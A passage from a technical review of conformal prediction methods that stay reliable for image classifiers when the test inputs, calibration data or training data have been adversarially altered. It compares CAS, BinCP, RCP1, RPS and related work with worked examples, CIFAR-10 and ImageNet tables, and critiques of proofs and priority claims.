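On CIFAR-10, BinCP produced small sets with about 150 samples, whereas corrected CAS deteriorated quickly below 2,000. When both methods used 2,000 samples, with σ = 0.25, r = 0.5 and a 90% coverage target, the average set had 3.48 labels with BinCP and 7.82 with CAS. At a 95% target, the averages were 4.56 and 9.95. CAS was also more sensitive to a mismatch between the noise used in training and in prediction. When the network was trained with σ = 0.12 but the smoothing used σ = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels even at r = 0.06, while BinCP returned 4.91 on average.

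On ImageNet, the two methods gave similar sets when neither corrected for sampling error, so BinCP's advantage there comes almost entirely from its smaller correction, not from a better bound on the attack. BinCP can also use scores with no upper or lower limit, such as a network's raw outputs before softmax, which the CAS bound cannot handle. For attacks limited in l1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), a special noise scheme lets the shares be computed exactly, so no correction is needed.

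### RCP1: one noisy copy

Even 150 runs per image are too many for some large models. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the number to one. Its method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy images with a higher coverage target. RCP1 needs no sampling margin because it doesn't estimate a smooth score.

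The argument certifies the coverage of the whole procedure instead of the score of each label:

1. Independent noise leaves the examples exchangeable, so the procedure covers clean test inputs at its chosen rate, on average over the data and the noise.
2. Fix the calibration set, its noise and one clean test input. The true label enters the set with some probability β over the test input's own noise. Whether it enters is a yes-or-no function of the noisy input, so the Gaussian bound applies. Under attack, the probability is still at least Φσ(Φσ⁻¹(β) − r).
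3. β differs between inputs and nobody knows its value for any of them, but its average is at least the chosen rate. The bound is a convex function of β, so the average of the bounds is at least the bound at the average.

For example, suppose β is 1 for half of the inputs and 0.8 for the other half, so its average is 0.9. With r/σ = 0.5, the bounds for the two halves are 1 and 0.634, which average 0.817. The bound computed from the average β is 0.783, which is lower, so using the average alone is safe.

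RCP1 therefore calibrates at Φσ(Φσ⁻¹(0.9) + r) to guarantee 90% coverage under attack. The table gives this rate and the average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for a 90% target and σ = 0.5. The RCP1 figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little.

| Radius | CAS, 2,000 samples | BinCP, 2,000 samples | RCP1, 1 sample | RCP1 calibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.95 | 2.56 | 2.94 | 93.6% |
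| 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 3.74 | 96.3% |
| 0.37 | 3.72 | 3.18 | 4.50 | 97.8% |
| 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 5.30 | 98.9% |
| 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 10.00 | 99.7% |

At the smallest radius in the table, RCP1 matches CAS with one two-thousandth of the network runs. At r = 0.75 it returns every label because its calibration set is too small. Conformal prediction needs about 370 calibration images to set a threshold at a rate of 99.7%, and RCP1 used about 205. A larger calibration set would remove this limit.

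Zargarbashi and colleagues found that RCP1's sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 samples. RCP1 saves the most time with large models. One of their ImageNet pipelines removes the noise with a diffusion model of 552 million parameters, then classifies the image with a vision transformer of 305 million. They estimate that this pipeline would process 5,000 images in 2 minutes 46 seconds with RCP1, against about 5 hours 55 minutes with BinCP at 128 samples. Both estimates assume that running time grows in proportion to the number of images and samples.

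In return, RCP1 gives a weaker guarantee than CAS or BinCP. With those two methods, if the ordinary set for a clean image contains the true label, so does the robust set for any permitted alteration of that image, apart from a small chance that the sampling margins fail. RCP1 guarantees only that coverage of altered images reaches the target on average, including over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break coverage, so the defender has to draw fresh noise after receiving the input. Because a single random draw decides which labels enter, RCP1's sets also vary more from run to run than BinCP's, and a user who submits the same image twice may get noticeably different sets.

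### Robustness without smoothing

Other methods obtain the score bounds from the network itself. Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, use neural network verifiers, programs that analyse a network's weights to bound its outputs over a region of inputs. The verifiers need full access to the model and are efficient only for a limited class of networks. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.02, the method gives about 4.45 labels per set. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report sets less than half that size at the same radius with BinCP. They compared against the published figure instead of rerunning both methods on one network, so some of the difference may come from the networks.

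Massena and colleagues' method, lip-rcp, uses Lipschitz-bounded networks, whose outputs can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The bound on a score then follows from the radius with almost no extra computation, which makes the method practical on ImageNet. However, the user needs a network designed this way and cannot use the method to protect an ordinary existing one. They report smaller sets and less computation than earlier methods.

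Like both approaches, RCP1 needs one network run per input, and Zargarbashi and colleagues report that it gives smaller sets at the small radii used in those papers. Their comparison used a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the result partly reflects a stronger model. Smoothing has the advantage of allowing that choice of model, but the deterministic methods do not depend on secret noise, and their guarantee carries over from each clean input to its altered versions.

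In later work, Zargarbashi and colleagues applied similar reasoning to certificates for single predictions, using a test whose average rate of wrongly approving a changed prediction stays below a chosen limit. Certification takes one network run, or 51 including the choice of label, compared with 2,000 for standard smoothing. On ImageNet at r = 0.14, however, the test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for standard smoothing.

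## When the calibration data have been altered

The defences so far assume clean calibration data, but a poisoning attack can raise the threshold on which they rely.

### What k altered points can do

Zargarbashi and colleagues let the attacker alter at most k of the n calibration points. The attacker either moves only a point's input, within the usual ball (feature poisoning), or replaces only its label (label poisoning). The smoothing bounds limit how far a small change to an image can move its smooth score, but a new label can lift a score from near 0 to near 1 if the attacker picks the label with the highest predicted probability.

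The number of altered points limits the damage in both cases. Suppose the threshold is the j-th lowest clean score and the attacker alters at most k points. At least j of the j+k lowest clean scores are then unchanged, so the new threshold cannot exceed the clean score in position j+k. With n calibration points, raising the threshold by one position lowers coverage by 1/(n+1) on average. Two altered points in a calibration set of 100 therefore reduce coverage by at most about two percentage points.

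### The lowest threshold that clean data could have produced

The defender sees the calibration set after the attack and does not know which points, if any, are false. CAS considers every clean set that the attacker could have started from and uses the lowest threshold among them. For features, the problem (Eq. 3 in the paper) is

q_low = min Quant(α; s(z₁, y₁), …, s(zₙ, yₙ)),

where each zᵢ lies in the ball around the observed input x̃ᵢ and at most k of the zᵢ differ from x̃ᵢ. For labels (Eq. 5), the inputs stay fixed and at most k labels may differ from the observed ones. The prediction set contains every label that scores at least q_low.

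Proposition 3.2 states that these sets cover the true label of a clean test input with probability at least 1−α. The proof is short:

1. The attacker changed at most k points, each within the permitted limit. Undoing those changes also takes at most k permitted changes, so the clean set is one of the candidates. (For binary data, the defender again swaps the limits on additions and deletions.)
2. The clean threshold q is therefore one of the values in the minimisation, and q_low ≤ q.
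3. Any label that scores at least q also scores at least q_low. As in Proposition 3.1, the robust set therefore contains the ordinary one and covers the true label at least as often.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the calibration data and the test input, because q_low ≤ q for every possible attack. Any lower threshold would also be safe, so the defender can use loose bounds on the scores and lose only efficiency.

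Suppose the defender observes the scores 0.12, 0.21, 0.34, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.93. With an 80% coverage target, the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.21. Each altered score differs from its original value by at most 0.1.

- With k = 0, the threshold stays at 0.21.
- With k = 1, the worst case is that 0.21 was originally 0.11. The two lowest clean scores were then 0.11 and 0.12, so the safe threshold is 0.12.
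- With k = 2, the two lowest scores could have been 0.02 and 0.11, which makes the safe threshold 0.11.
- A larger k changes nothing, because the third score could not have been below 0.24.

### Solving the two problems

Eq. 3 is hard to solve directly because it involves searching over the inputs of a neural network. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace each input with its score, which may lie anywhere between the lower and upper smoothing bounds. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each calibration point has one yes-or-no variable for whether its score is at or below the threshold and another for whether the attacker altered it, so 150 calibration points require 300 such variables.

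The label program needs no relaxation. It has one yes-or-no variable for each pair of calibration point and label, so 150 points need 1,500 variables with ten classes and 150,000 with a thousand. Zargarbashi and colleagues solve it with MOSEK, a commercial solver, and report times of a few minutes. If a user stops the solver early, the safe value to use is its proven lower bound on q_low, because the best solution found so far may still be above q_low.

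They leave faster algorithms to future work, but sorting is enough for either problem on its own. For a threshold t to be possible, at least j points must have lower bounds at or below t. Since only k scores can have moved, at least j−k observed scores must already be there. These two conditions are also sufficient, so

q_low = the larger of the (j−k)-th lowest observed score and the j-th lowest lower bound.

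If k is at least j, only the second term remains. For label poisoning, a point's lower bound is the smallest score that any label gives it. In the example with k = 1, the two terms are 0.12 and 0.11, which gives 0.12 as before.

With 100 to 150 calibration points and a 90% target, j in the formula is between 10 and 15. Once the attacker can flip that many labels, the threshold drops to the scores of the least likely labels, and the sets include almost every label. Defending against feature poisoning enlarges the sets less when r is small, because the lower bounds stay close to the observed scores.

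### Sampling error in the altered scores

Label poisoning needs no sampling correction because CAS uses unsmoothed scores in that case. For feature poisoning, Proposition 6.2 applies two margins to each calibration point's lower bound. One is the DKW margin used in the evasion case, and the other is a Hoeffding margin, as in RSCP+. The Hoeffding margin is needed because the test score is an average over random draws, and the threshold has to be comparable with the averages that the clean calibration inputs would have given.

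The Hoeffding margin has the same formula as the DKW margin. (The proposition has the number of calibration points in place of m, but the inequality requires the number of noise samples, which the paper's appendix uses.) With 10,000 samples and the same settings as before, the margin lowers the bound on the narrow score from 0.401 to 0.378. As in the evasion case, the defender also calibrates at α−η instead of α.

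### What the defence costs on CIFAR-10

Zargarbashi and colleagues had no earlier method to compare with, so they measured CAS against ordinary conformal prediction. For label flips, they found:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary coverage under attack | Robust coverage under attack | Robust coverage on clean data | Robust set size on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 1.41 |
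| 1 | 0.872 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.901 | 0.923 | 1.62 |

Protecting against two label flips makes the prediction sets 15% larger. Einbinder and colleagues had found that ordinary conformal prediction tolerates random labelling errors, but these results show that a few deliberate errors are enough to lower coverage. The measured drop of 2.5 percentage points after the first flip seems too large, though, because one flip can lower coverage by only about one point when the calibration set has 100 to 150 examples. A smaller calibration set or a difference in how the two methods round the quantile might explain the rest of the drop.

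To test feature poisoning, Zargarbashi et al. ran projected gradient descent on every calibration image and then chose the k altered images that raised the threshold most. The coverage of ordinary prediction sets fell slightly for small k and significantly when the attacker could alter every image. The coverage of the robust sets stayed above the target even then. The next table gives the average set sizes.

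| Radius | Alterable images | Set size, uncorrected | Set size, corrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 94.6% |
| 0.12 | all | 2.47 | 3.17 | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.752 | 1.756 | 94.0% |
| 0.25 | all | 4.48 | 7.32 | 99.6% |

With three alterable images, neither the radius nor the correction matters much, since the threshold can fall by only three places. If the attacker can alter every image, every lower bound and sampling margin matters, and at r = 0.25 the corrected sets contain 7.32 of the ten labels on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the loss of efficiency from robustness to poisoning as small, which is fair for a few altered points or a small radius, but not when every image can be altered at r = 0.25.

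### Defending against both attacks at once

The two defences combine easily because one changes the threshold and the other changes the test scores. The defender returns every label whose upper bound U(x̃, y) is at least q_low. This bound is no lower than the label's clean score, and q_low is no higher than the clean threshold, so the set contains every label that the ordinary set would have contained on clean data.

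Combining the evasion and poisoning defences enlarges the sets more than either does alone. In the ten-score example with k = 1, suppose that an evasion attack can move a test score by 0.1. An ordinary set contains labels that score at least 0.21. The evasion defence alone lowers this threshold to 0.11 and the poisoning defence alone lowers it to 0.12, while the two together admit every label that scores above 0.02. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the combined sets are comparatively large but do not report measured sizes. Proposition 6.2 assumes a clean test input, so a fully corrected combination would need further margins at test time.

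### Attacks outside the threat model

The guarantee assumes that the attacker leaves the number of calibration points unchanged. Suppose the ten scores above are clean and the attacker deletes the two lowest. With eight points and an 80% target, the threshold is the lowest remaining score, 0.34. The CAS defence would lower it no further than 0.24, which is still above the clean threshold of 0.21, so the proof no longer applies.

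CAS also does not protect against attacks that inflate the sets, and if the attacker inflates them by poisoning the calibration data, the defence enlarges them further. For example, if the attacker lowers the two smallest scores to 0.02 and 0.11, a defender who allows for two altered points lowers the threshold again, to 0.01.

Attackers can also achieve the same result by altering the training data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who poison the training set to change how uncertain the model appears on chosen inputs, without changing its predicted labels or coverage. A doctor who uses set size to decide which cases need a closer look could then be misled without any visible drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues found that existing defences against ordinary data poisoning did not stop these attacks.

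### Partitions and votes

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, address all three gaps with a method called reliable prediction sets (RPS). It limits the influence of each data point by splitting the data into separate parts:

1. A fixed rule, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each training image to a part. Adding or removing one image therefore affects only one part.
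2. A separate classifier learns from each part. A label's score depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it, so one poisoned image can change at most one vote.
3. The same rule splits the calibration set. Each part has its own threshold and produces its own prediction set.
4. The final set contains the labels that appear in enough of these sets. With 22 parts and a 90% target, a label must appear in at least 18.

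RPS then certifies individual inputs. A prediction set is coverage-reliable if no permitted poisoning can remove a label from it, and size-reliable if none can add one. The attacker may insert points, delete points or flip labels. Changing an image counts as a deletion plus an insertion, however large the change.

The calibration certificate works by counting votes. A label in all 22 sets is guaranteed to keep the 18 votes it needs after four poisoned points but not after five, while a label in only two sets cannot reach 18 even after 15. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images, over 93% of prediction sets were coverage-reliable against four poisoned points, and over 87% were size-reliable against 15.

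Poisoned training data are harder to defend against because they change both the calibration scores and the test scores. With 100 classifiers, only just over 34% of sets were coverage-reliable against four poisoned training points, and the average set grew to 3.18 labels. Splitting the data also makes each classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-100, splitting the data into ten parts reduced accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average set had more than 42 labels.

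Reliability differs from coverage because it compares a set with the one that clean data would have given, which may itself miss the true label. An empty set is always coverage-reliable, since it has no labels for an attack to remove. In the calibration experiment, clean coverage was 90.2% and up to 7% of sets lacked a certificate, so the certificates guarantee only about 83% coverage on those test images after four poisoned points. CAS keeps the full 90% target under the attacks it allows for, but it does not identify which individual sets an attacker could have changed.

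Scholten and Günnemann also state that RPS keeps the chosen coverage on clean data, but their proof has a gap because it assumes that the 22 sets miss the true label independently. All 22 sets are for the same test image, and the true label of a hard image tends to score below many thresholds at once. With 22 parts of nine calibration points each and a 90% target, each threshold is the lowest of nine scores, and each set on its own covers the true label 90% of the time. But a label needs 18 votes, so its score must reach the 18th-lowest threshold, which is stricter than most, and coverage falls to about 84%. The shortfall did not appear in their experiments, where the parts were larger, and it does not affect the counting argument behind the reliability certificates.

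### Whether CAS was first

Zargarbashi and colleagues write that theirs is the first conformal method designed to handle poisoning. Scholten and Günnemann name two other works that certify coverage when calibration data are corrupt, one of which predates the CAS paper.

*ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) studies price feeds for blockchains, where an attacker can manipulate some of the markets that supply the prices. Each of K sources has its own prediction set, which the method updates as new prices arrive. If at most β sources are corrupt, the combined set contains the values that appear in at least K−β of the individual sets. The paper proves a bound on how often this set misses the true price over the long run. The method has no fixed calibration set, and the attacker can change a corrupt source's data without limit.

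The other work, *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the same conference as CAS. It deals with organisations such as hospitals that calibrate a shared model without pooling their data. Each one is supposed to send a histogram of its scores, but malicious participants can send anything. The method discards the histograms that differ most from the rest. If honest participants outnumber malicious ones, coverage is at least 1−α minus error terms that depend on the amount of honest data and on how much honest participants differ from one another.

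The claim to be first is therefore too broad as worded. These two works don't rule out a narrower claim, that CAS is the first method to guarantee the full 1−α coverage for ordinary split conformal prediction when an attacker alters a limited number of points in a single calibration set.
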